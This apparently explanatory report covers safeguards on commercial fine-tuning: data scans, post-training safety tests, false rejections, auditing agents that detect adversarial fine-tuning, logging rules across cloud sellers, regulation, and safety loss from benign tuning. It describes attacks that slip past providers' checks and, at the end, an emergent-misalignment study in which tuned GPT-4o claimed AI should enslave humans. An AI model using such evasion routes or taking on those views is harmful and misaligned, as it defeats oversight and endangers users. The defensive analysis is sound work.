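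After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often the answers contain the same four kinds of content. In similar safety evaluations that Microsoft offers customers for their own applications, one version of GPT-4o tries to provoke harmful answers, and another labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. If a tuned model gives too many harmful answers, the customer cannot deploy it and again learns only which categories it failed. Microsoft also requires a safety evaluation before anyone can use the model from a paused job, so a customer can't avoid the test by stopping a job early.

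Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check. It logs only whether the model is deployable, which limits how much customer material it keeps but probably makes a disputed result harder to review.

Once the model is in use, filters check every request and answer as it passes through. Microsoft states that this applies to base and tuned models alike, and that its systems and staff also look for patterns that suggest misuse. An approved customer can get some of these checks changed, but not all of them:

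| Stage | What Microsoft examines | Can a customer get it relaxed? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Uploaded data | No, the thresholds are fixed |
| Before release | Answers from the tuned model | No, the thresholds are fixed |
| During use | Each request and answer | Yes, with approval to change the content filters |
| Over time | Patterns of use | Sometimes; "managed" customers may apply |

If a customer's filters and monitoring have both been changed, the two checks before release are the main automatic safeguards left at full strength. Microsoft doesn't say why it keeps these checks fixed, but this would be a good reason.

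OpenAI similarly tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda, sensitive data and advice on illicit acts, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. It blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category, and each category has its own limit. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests, since a model can pass in all 13 categories and still be wrong for a particular product.

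Most of these categories come from content moderation, and they are better suited to catching an abusive chatbot than to the dangers for which frontier developers vet customers. Instructions for breaking into a company's network may contain no violent, sexual or hateful language. OpenAI's illicit category could cover them, although OpenAI's example is shoplifting. Neither company's description mentions testing whether a tuned model gives expert help with hacking or biology.

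Testing the finished model is more informative than scanning the data, because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that most well-intentioned developers probably don't realise when this has happened to their model. Testing matters even more for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the grader also shapes the model.

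### When honest customers are refused

In February 2025, an Azure customer found that permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models did not exempt its training data from Microsoft's checks. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, explained that her organisation had this permission and wanted to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's data check rejected the job for violence, apparently because of 70 examples. Ayala wrote that the classifier needed those examples and asked whether the organisation's existing authorisation could extend to training. The thread shows no answer.

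Her case shows a weakness in scanning a file for harmful content without considering whether that content is input or output. In a classifier's training data, the violent passage is the input and the desired output is a label, such as "violent", whereas in data for an abusive chatbot the violent passage is the output. Microsoft's description of its scan does not mention this difference. A provider that considered it could accept Ayala's examples and then restrict the deployed model to returning only the labels, which would leave a dishonest customer with little to misuse.

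OpenAI's customers have had similar trouble. An academic who studies political discourse reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that OpenAI had accepted the fine-tuning task for GPT-3.5 but blocked it for GPT-4o mini. The data contained some crude language. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the offending posts, but then the new model's results could not have been compared with the old ones. The researcher then tried a public collection of tweets that other academics use as a benchmark, and OpenAI blocked that too. Almost three weeks after asking OpenAI to exempt the data, the researcher had received no reply.

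Customers can't reliably tell in advance which examples will get a training file refused. OpenAI recommends its public moderation tool for checking training data, but the tool and the fine-tuning screen give different results. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, from October 2025, a customer reported that the tool had flagged none of the examples in a file that OpenAI refused for several newer models. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one customer got a file accepted by deleting everything the tool flagged. Another did the same, which left only 6% of the original examples, and OpenAI still refused the file.

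Azure customers have met the same mismatch. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, used OpenAI's moderation tool to clean data that included film and television scenes, but Microsoft rejected the file for violence without identifying the lines. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, had images rejected as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, although Microsoft had accepted the same files a month earlier. A Microsoft moderator suggested that OpenAI had tightened its rules and said that images containing people or faces were also excluded from training.

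The test of the finished model can also go wrong, usually with worse consequences for the customer. A customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a data set that had passed before, but this time the model failed. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, and that customers should be able to retry rejected jobs after a day or two. In February 2026, the test itself failed to run. According to the log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model for about 47 minutes. It then tried three times to run a safety test and gave up because of an internal error. Several other customers reported the same fault, some with entirely different data.

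A wrongly rejected training job can cost a customer little money but still cause delay. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had rejected a $500 job for "harassment", although the data was meant to teach the model a specialised programming language. He had ignored earlier false alarms because those jobs cost only $5. OpenAI's automated support later explained that the company had never charged him for the failed job, but he wrote that his next attempt had been stuck at the validation stage for a week.

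These complaints can't show how often false rejections happen. People whose jobs succeed rarely post about it, and forum readers can't inspect the data to see whether the provider was right. Cases where the same data passed and later failed are more convincing, because the customer had changed nothing. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published a false-rejection rate for its fine-tuning checks.

False rejections can also discourage customers from making their models safer. Qi and colleagues found that adding examples of refusals to the training data restored some of a model's safety. These examples must contain dangerous requests, and one participant in the February 2026 thread warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file because of them.

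### Should approval relax the checks?

In Ayala's case, a provider that knows its customer runs a moderation service could reasonably accept violent text in the training data, since the customer's business explains why the text is there. The exception should be narrow, because needing violent text to train a classifier does not justify including sexual material or using the finished model for anything except classification.

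There is much less reason to relax the test of the fine-tuned model. That test checks for damage to the model's behaviour, which an honest customer can cause as easily as a dishonest one. A specialist who needs a model with fewer refusals would be better served by a variant the developer has trained and tested for that purpose than by a lower pass mark for a model nobody has studied.

The model's intended users also matter. A provider could reasonably accept a higher risk of offensive answers from a tool that 20 trained moderators use inside one company than from a chatbot on a public website. The same approved company could build either, so an exception should apply to a particular model and its users rather than to the customer's whole account. This also limits the damage if someone steals the customer's credentials.

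Providers could safely give approved customers better explanations of why a file failed before relaxing any checks. Detailed explanations would save honest customers days of trial and error, but providers have a reason not to give them to strangers, because they would help a malicious customer prepare the next file. A provider could show a verified customer which lines were rejected and offer a human review without changing its thresholds, which might have been enough for the academic with the political tweets.

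It would be a mistake to automatically exempt approved customers from checks on their data and models. The checks are useful partly because they also apply to people who passed the vetting by deception. If approved customers could skip these checks, a dishonest employee who passed the identity check would face no further obstacle before release.

### Auditing the whole job

Researchers have shown that screening training examples one at a time is not enough to stop a determined attacker, so some have examined the data and the resulting model together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives this task to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and choose its next steps.

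Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for auditing. For each fine-tuning job, it could read the training examples, have other copies of a model summarise the whole file, and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also write small programs and run the 330 harmful requests compiled by Qi and colleagues, adapting them to anything suspicious in the data. This let it form a hypothesis from the data and test it on the model, much as a human investigator would. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

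The test set had eight malicious jobs, based on attacks that other researchers had published, and five harmless ones. Egler and colleagues trained all the models through OpenAI's public service, whose own checks stopped none of the jobs. They audited each model 20 separate times and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of audits of harmless models would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the auditor detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs when it had its full set of tools.

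| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs detected, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| The standard set of harmful requests only | 19.4% |
| The training examples only | 23.1% |
| Both, plus its own questions to the two models | 35.6% |
| The full set of tools | 56.2% |

Testing the model and reading the data are roughly the two checks Microsoft runs before release, but neither did well alone. Combining them helped because the auditor could use what it found in the data to decide what to ask the model. At least some audits caught each of the eight attacks, including attacks that ordinary safety tests had missed.

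The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and five data sets are a small sample of what real customers train on. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% raised detection only to 60.1%.

Some high scores for harmless jobs were also partly correct. The harmless set included Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that had weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, and a model tuned on Kashmiri that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted alarms on these as errors because no attacker was involved. For a provider, such an alarm would still correctly indicate that the model had lost some of its safeguards, which a benign customer needs to know.

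Using several auditors per job reduced false alarms. In one arrangement, a lead auditor reviewed ten earlier audits before giving its own score. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, while a single auditor with the same tools detected 5.6%. This arrangement requires at least eleven audits per job instead of one.

Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers can still often evade their auditor and that it needs improvement before providers rely on it. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a stronger model would probably detect more. But attackers can also improve, and the researchers expect some to design data that confuses or distracts the auditor.

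In later work, *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through a model before and after tuning and compares its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method filters out changes that reflect only writing style and measures what remains. It doesn't need harmful examples for comparison or answers from the model, but it does need access to the weights, which a provider of hosted fine-tuning has.

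Parekh tested the method mainly on models whose training data mixed harmful medical advice with sound advice. On a model with half a billion parameters (weights), it detected the harmful training every time, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. The detection threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 2.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text did not trigger it. The method worked well on three of four small models from different developers, the largest of which had about two billion parameters.

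These figures are far better than the auditor's, but they come from an easier test. Frontier models are much larger than the ones Parekh tested, and Parekh's main experiments covered one kind of harm, whereas Egler and colleagues used eight attacks on commercial models. A provider could combine the two methods by running the internal comparison, which takes little compute, on every job and sending the suspicious jobs to an auditing agent.

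In *SLDR* (2026), the provider instead restores the model's safety behaviour after training, without having to decide whether the customer was malicious. The provider looks for the layers that most affect the model's refusals and repairs them using harmful requests paired with safe answers. The same repair could help a careless customer and thwart a malicious one. It would suit customers like the school-app company better than detection does, as long as the repaired model still performs the task they trained it for.

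### How vetting and technical checks cover for each other

Suppose the provider in the previous section's invented example uses both vetting and auditing. There are ten thousand honest applicants and ten malicious ones, and vetting stops 5% of the honest ones and 80% of the malicious ones. Everyone who gets access trains one model, and the provider blocks every job flagged by an auditor as good as the one Egler and colleagues tested.

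| Checks in use | Malicious customers who get a model into use | Chance that at least one does | Honest customers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting only | 2.0 | 89% | 500 |
| Auditing only | 4.4 | Over 99% | 100 |
| Both | 0.9 | 60% | 595 |

Together, the two checks stop more than nine out of ten malicious customers, although neither is very good alone. But a 60% chance that at least one malicious customer gets through is still far too high if the possible harm is a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently. An organised group that can build a convincing front company may also be better at disguising its data, so the benefit of combining the checks is probably smaller than calculated.

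When a technical check misses some malicious jobs, vetting helps mainly by limiting the number of attempts. If the check has a 56.2% chance of catching each malicious job, someone who can keep opening new accounts has an 82% chance of getting at least one through in three independent attempts, and a 94% chance in five. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, which is fair to honest customers but also makes repeated attempts cheap. A provider that knows who its customers are can pause an account after the first serious alarm and refuse to let the same person return under another name.

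Knowing the customer also helps a reviewer interpret a warning from an audit. Suppose an audit finds that a tuned model answers questions about poisons. If the customer is a poison-control centre, the reviewer can call the centre, ask for the project's documents and suggest a fix. With an anonymous account, the reviewer has only the data and the model to go on, and must risk either blocking an honest customer or releasing a dangerous model.

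Technical checks still work when the provider is wrong about the customer. A dishonest chemist at a real drug company and a thief using the company's credentials would both pass as the approved customer, but an audit examines what they train. An alarm from the audit may be the first sign that something is wrong with the account, and the provider can contact the company's named representative instead of the person who submitted the job.

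Checks before release can't detect misuse that starts later. A customer could train a harmless model to translate chemistry papers and, a year later, use it to translate instructions for making explosives. The provider therefore has a reason to be more careful about reducing its monitoring of an approved customer than about accepting a few violent passages in a classifier's training file.

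## Who enforces the rules when a cloud platform sells the access?

The cloud platform mostly enforces the rules. When a company fine-tunes Claude on Amazon's cloud or GPT-5 on Microsoft's, the cloud company holds the account, stores the tuned model and can cut the customer off. The model's developer, Anthropic or OpenAI, normally sees neither the training data nor the traffic. A malicious customer turned away by one seller can try another, so the least careful seller strongly affects who gets in. No law in force appears to require any of these companies to vet the customers who fine-tune.

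### One tuned model on Amazon's cloud

A company that tunes Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock to moderate its forum has an account with AWS and pays AWS, but it must also follow Anthropic's rules on how customers may use Claude. AWS warns public-sector customers that some of a model provider's restrictions are absolute, while others allow a use if the provider approves it or grants an exception. A police force that wants to use a model for a restricted kind of surveillance may therefore have to ask the developer for permission, even though AWS runs the model.

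AWS knows the company as an account holder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that providers can apply while a model is in use, found that the large platforms authenticate accounts and can trace requests back to them, but it describes this as "not full regulatory KYC". A login proves which account a request came from but reveals little about the company behind the account or what that company wants. Some access levels depend on spending instead. Customers of OpenAI's ordinary service move up its usage tiers after paying between $5 and $1,000.

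AWS does not share a customer's training data with third parties and keeps none of it after the training job ends. This protects the customer's secrets, but if AWS later suspects a problem with the tuned model, it has no copy of the data to examine and must ask the customer for one. Anthropic can't examine the data either, because model developers have no access to the AWS accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

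If automated checks find a possible violation during use, AWS emails the address on the account and asks for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS doesn't describe a separate way for Anthropic to suspend access.

| | Claude tuned on Bedrock | GPT tuned on Azure | GPT tuned at OpenAI |
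|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account | AWS | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Whose rules apply | AWS's and Anthropic's | Microsoft's | OpenAI's |
| Training data after the job | AWS keeps none | Stored until the customer deletes it | Stored until the customer deletes it |
| Can the developer see the traffic? | No | No | Yes, unless the customer is exempt |
| Who can suspend access | AWS | Microsoft | OpenAI |

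Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, enforces its rules separately from OpenAI. It states that customers' prompts, answers and training data are not available to OpenAI, and that the models it hosts do not interact with OpenAI's own services. It describes no arrangement for learning which customers OpenAI has banned. Ansari leaves Azure out of his survey because he regards it as OpenAI's service inside Microsoft's business controls, which is reasonable for a list of technical features but does not account for the separate enforcement.

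The platform also runs the controls outside the model, such as filters and suspension, which Ansari concludes can survive fine-tuning. But he rates account identity checks as adequate in only two of the six combinations of attacker and skill level where they apply.

### What each seller keeps, and who may read it

A seller that keeps a log of prompts and answers can look back when a customer's behaviour becomes suspicious. The terms vary by seller and by model:

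| Seller and model | What it logs | Kept for | Who reviews it | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Approved customers |
| Azure, OpenAI models | Samples that suggest abuse | Up to 30 days (2025 figure) | Software, then Microsoft staff | Approved customers |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Software | Eligible customers, on request |
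| Bedrock, Claude Fable | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Software; AWS staff for flagged traffic | Some large customers, until 31 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Software, then Google staff | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Software, then Google staff; Anthropic also receives Fable 5 data | Projects approved by the developer |

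The Azure figure comes from a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). Microsoft's main description of its data handling gives no number of days.

AWS and Google set their logging rules by base model and don't mention tuned versions, which presumably inherit the base model's rules. That would mean very little logging for the forum company. AWS didn't change retention for Claude models older than Fable 5, and for at least one of them, Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing regardless of the customer's settings, according to AWS's *Data retention*. So there may be no record of how a retrained Claude model is used, while records for an unmodified Fable are kept for 30 days. This is less worrying than it sounds because Haiku is an older model. But the rules are based on the base model's ability and don't account for how tuning may have changed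 its refusals.

Buying from the developer leaves a better record than buying through a cloud platform. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs, even to customers who have it for other work. However, eligibility depends on the type of request, so OpenAI might retain data from an approved customer's training job but not from their later use of the model. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption from data retention for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It gives the customer written notice in advance, which is fair to honest companies but would also alert a customer who is misusing the model.

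Exemptions from human review usually exist for good reasons, such as a hospital's duty to protect patients or a law firm's duty to its clients. On Azure, an exempt customer's prompts may still go through automated review as they arrive, but Microsoft stores none of them for its staff to read. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If the software detects signs of serious or repeated abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to accept human review again or risk losing access. In milder cases, Microsoft says, customers typically get a chance to explain or fix the problem first.

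Google's exemption is the broadest, because customers don't have to ask for it. Google Cloud logs flagged Gemini prompts only for customers on its standard online terms. Those with a Master Agreement, a separately negotiated contract, are exempt by default. The same contract exempts them from human review when they use Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), although Google logs that model's traffic inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Google in effect treats a negotiated contract as evidence of trustworthiness. The contract is some evidence that the company is trustworthy, but almost none that every employee is, and a dishonest employee would be better hidden at such a company than at a small firm on the standard terms.

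Monitoring can be light even when one company is both developer and platform, as Amazon is for Nova Forge, which allows deeper changes than fine-tuning. For Nova Forge models deployed through its SageMaker service, AWS relies entirely on automated classifiers to detect abuse, stores no prompts or answers, and rules out human review, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. AWS can question a customer and suspend access, but its only evidence would be the classifiers' results.

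### The rules for Claude Fable

Anthropic has gone furthest in imposing its own conditions on the platforms. It designates its most capable models, all versions of Fable and Mythos so far, as "Covered Models". By default, every seller must keep the prompts sent to these models and the models' answers for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that these policies "follow the model" onto Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

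To use Fable on Bedrock, a customer must switch on a setting called "aws_review", either for the whole account in one region or for a single project. Otherwise, Bedrock refuses the request. The setting lets AWS keep everything the customer sends to Fable for up to 30 days and have its staff review it. A company's administrators can block the setting, which stops their colleagues from using Fable through AWS.

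When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to let AWS pass their data to Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker. Many companies had chosen Bedrock so that their data would stay inside AWS. By November, AWS was doing the review itself and sharing nothing with Anthropic. Google Cloud still requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic.

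AWS's new arrangement is better for privacy but probably worse for catching organised misuse. The networks that copied Claude's answers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and several clouds, and Anthropic found them by comparing accounts. If each platform reviews only its own traffic, a campaign can look ordinary on every one of them.

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who can't accept even this much retention. It developed the scheme with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends alerts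 to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Customers must provide their own staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the bank that receives the warning also wants to stop them. It offers much less protection when the customer's own management is the problem, because the customer then receives a warning about itself. Anthropic still filters all traffic in real time and can withdraw the arrangement, but it relies heavily on having chosen these customers well.

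OpenAI's rival scheme, Private Safety Processing, keeps the stored data under the customer's control but sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A signal that reaches the developer is more useful when the customer is the suspect, but OpenAI would have to act on a warning without being able to read the evidence.

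These policies don't apply to any fine-tuned Claude model today, because Anthropic applies them only to its listed Covered Models, and customers can't fine-tune those. If Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune Fable, the retention rule would presumably extend to the tuned versions, but Anthropic has not said so.

### Why the weakest seller matters most

Several companies may sell the same model. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that businesses can buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and that since October 2026 a selected group can also get them from Google, on the same invoice as their other cloud services. Each seller decides for itself whom to accept.

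In an example with invented figures, three sellers offer equally useful models, and every malicious applicant tries all three. The first seller stops 90% of these applicants, the second 80% and the third 30%. If the checks work independently, the chance that all three stop an applicant is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so about 78% of malicious applicants get access from at least one seller.

| Change | Calculation | Malicious applicants who get in somewhere |
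|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 78% |
| The best seller improves from 90% to 99% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 76% |
| The worst seller improves from 30% to 80% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 42% |

The best seller cut its own failures by 90%, which may have been expensive, but this barely reduces total failures across all sellers. Bringing the worst seller up to the standard of the second seller cuts the total nearly in half.

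Real checks are unlikely to be independent. If anyone who can fool a strict seller can also fool a lax one, the share who get in somewhere equals the share who pass the laxest check, 70%. Improving the strictest seller's check would not change that share, but if the laxest seller stopped 80% of people, it would fall to 20%. At the other extreme, each seller might let through entirely different people, and with these figures everyone would get in somewhere.

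The problem is smaller for fine-tuning than the example suggests, because sellers currently offer different tunable models. Someone who wants to retrain GPT-5 has to get past Microsoft's checks, even if other sellers are less strict. But few attackers need one particular model, and if an open model can do the task, anyone can download and fine-tune it without being vetted.

The usual argument for a rule that binds every seller is that no seller has much reason to solve this alone. A platform that adds a week of checks loses honest customers to a faster competitor, while most of the applicants it rejects can still get what they want elsewhere.

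### What the companies have promised

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. Some, including Nvidia's, list customer checks or limits on fine-tuning as possible measures. These measures are optional, so a company can follow its framework without using them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

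The wording is the main obstacle to relying on these documents. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that it is often unclear who makes them. Several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall together. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what companies have written, and a company with a vague framework may still vet its customers carefully. But if a seller promises to apply customer checks "as appropriate", an outsider couldn't show that it had broken that promise.

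### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law does not require them to vet anyone, but if a company promised in its framework to check every fine-tuning customer, the state might be able to enforce that promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, since a company that doesn't mention customer checks can't be fined for skipping them.

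New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code lists restricting access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, but developers can choose others.

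The United States came closest to imposing a direct duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The proposal does not appear to have taken effect since. It would have dealt mainly with foreigners renting computing power, so it would have done little to stop an American company from tuning a hosted model for a bad purpose.

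The three main proposals in Congress in December 2026 would create a federal regulator that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. None is law. Their central provisions concern what a model can do and largely let the seller choose its customers.

Rules based on computing power are also poorly suited to fine-tuning. Ansari points out that the EU presumes a model to be risky when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the revoked American order used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty. A customer who removes a model's refusals with ten examples adds almost nothing to the operation count. Proposals for customer checks have the same gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sellers identify the buyers of computing power and that governments keep a global registry of chips, but these measures are meant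 to stop enormous training runs, not small fine-tuning jobs.

### Shared standards and shared lists

Sellers could agree on a minimum standard for checking customers, or tell each other whom they have turned away. A minimum standard would directly improve the weakest seller's checks. It could require every seller to confirm that an organisation exists, review the purpose of any fine-tuning, and keep enough records to investigate a complaint. It would have to specify results as well as steps, because a seller can look up a company number and still accept every shell company that applies.

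Sharing the names of rejected applicants does little to stop a malicious applicant who knows which seller is weakest. If the three sellers in the example shared every rejection, each applicant would get only one attempt. A malicious applicant who chose a seller at random would get in 33% of the time, but one who chose the weakest seller would get in 70% of the time, compared with 78% without sharing.

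The harm to honest applicants would be much larger. If each seller wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently, only about one in 8,000 is rejected by all three. If the sellers share rejections, one wrong rejection is enough to exclude an applicant from the whole market, and that happens to one in 20.

Feldman and colleagues propose a list limited to customers whom a seller has caught misusing a model, which would avoid most of these problems. The list would be short, and each entry would rest on evidence of what the customer did. It could still include innocent people, such as the Azure customers whose keys Storm-2139 stole, if an investigator mistook them for the culprits.

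Privacy is a serious objection to any such list. A person could lose access to a whole class of tools because of a record they have never seen, held by companies they have never dealt with. Sellers could reduce the harm by telling people when they are listed, hearing appeals and deleting old entries. They could also exchange scrambled versions of ID numbers, so that a seller would learn about a listed person only if that person applied to it. Scrambling wouldn't protect someone listed by mistake, because their ID number would still match.

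Antitrust law is a further difficulty, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone risk being accused of a boycott. The worry is plausible here because the customers Anthropic has accused most publicly, of copying Claude's abilities, are rival AI companies. A single entry on a list run by the leading developers could both protect the public and keep out a competitor. An independent body that checked the evidence and let each seller decide for itself would be easier to defend, though sellers under pressure might treat every entry as a ban.

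A developer can also set a minimum through its contracts with the platforms, without a law or a list. Anthropic made 30 days of retention a condition of selling Fable, and it could make a review of purpose a condition of tuning any future model. The Fable rules suggest that such a condition might weaken over time. Within six months of the launch, AWS had stopped passing customers' data to Anthropic, and some of the largest customers had temporary exemptions from retention.

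## What risks do end users face from an approved company's tuned model?

Customer checks protect end users from dishonest companies, but they do little for a patient using a clinic's help desk if the clinic's well-intentioned tuning has made its model refuse less or give worse advice. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that tuning on ordinary medical, legal and financial data can do this, though the effect ranges from no damage to the loss of most of a model's refusals. The clinic is usually responsible for the result, but European law almost never treats it as the provider of the model it changed.

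### How much safety ordinary data removes

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass through each data set. They then measured each model's average refusal rate across seven safety benchmarks. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
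|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code removed almost none of Qwen3's refusals but most of Llama 3.2's, so a company can't predict the damage from its data alone. These results come from single runs on small models, and Seth and colleagues work for a company that sells commercial licences for its repair software.

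Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much less damage. After training on health, legal or financial data, safety-trained models with one to three billion parameters complied with harmful requests only 3.3 percentage points more often on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B trained on health data. Much of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions and contract clauses, which may change a chatbot's behavior less than conversations do. Paramkusham also caught a scoring error that had inflated one model's apparent failures several-fold because the software missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

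Real conversations can be poor training data, even when professionals wrote them. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate about 100,000 doctors' replies from an online consultation site. Only 27.68% counted as relatively safe under rules for patient-facing chatbots, which penalise faults such as overconfident diagnoses. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 38.0% of the time after training on unscreened replies, and 74.7% after training on a set made up mostly of replies rewritten for safety. The gap shows how much the choice of data matters, but it doesn't measure how much safety the original model lost, because both figures describe tuned models.

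Besides changing what a model refuses, tuning can make it more likely to abandon a correct judgement under pressure. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave models cases in which the patient's account contradicts the clinical findings, such as a patient who denies drinking despite blood tests that point to alcohol. Qwen3-8B abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, while a medically tuned version abandoned 50% (14 of 28). A standard accuracy test on tidy case descriptions found no significant difference among the study's seven models.

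Safety tests can give opposite results for the same families of models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), medical tuning raised the share of unsafe answers by 59.6 percentage points for a model called UltraMedical and lowered it by 35.8 points for one called Aloe, whose training data included safety examples. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a study of models that direct care robots, reports that UltraMedical models became safer and Aloe models less safe. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a different product.

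Larger models do not necessarily lose less safety when tuned. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, tuning lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. All of these results come from open models that are probably far smaller than GPT-5, so they don't show how much safety GPT-5 would lose.

The loss of safety seems to come more from what the model learns than from the mechanics of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a small Llama model became much more harmful after training on people's answers to harmless questions, but lost very little safety after training on its own answers to the same questions.

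### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This can affect users who ask for nothing harmful, whereas lost refusals matter mainly when somebody makes a harmful request.

Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and later in the journal Nature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the answers, not just how to write bad code.

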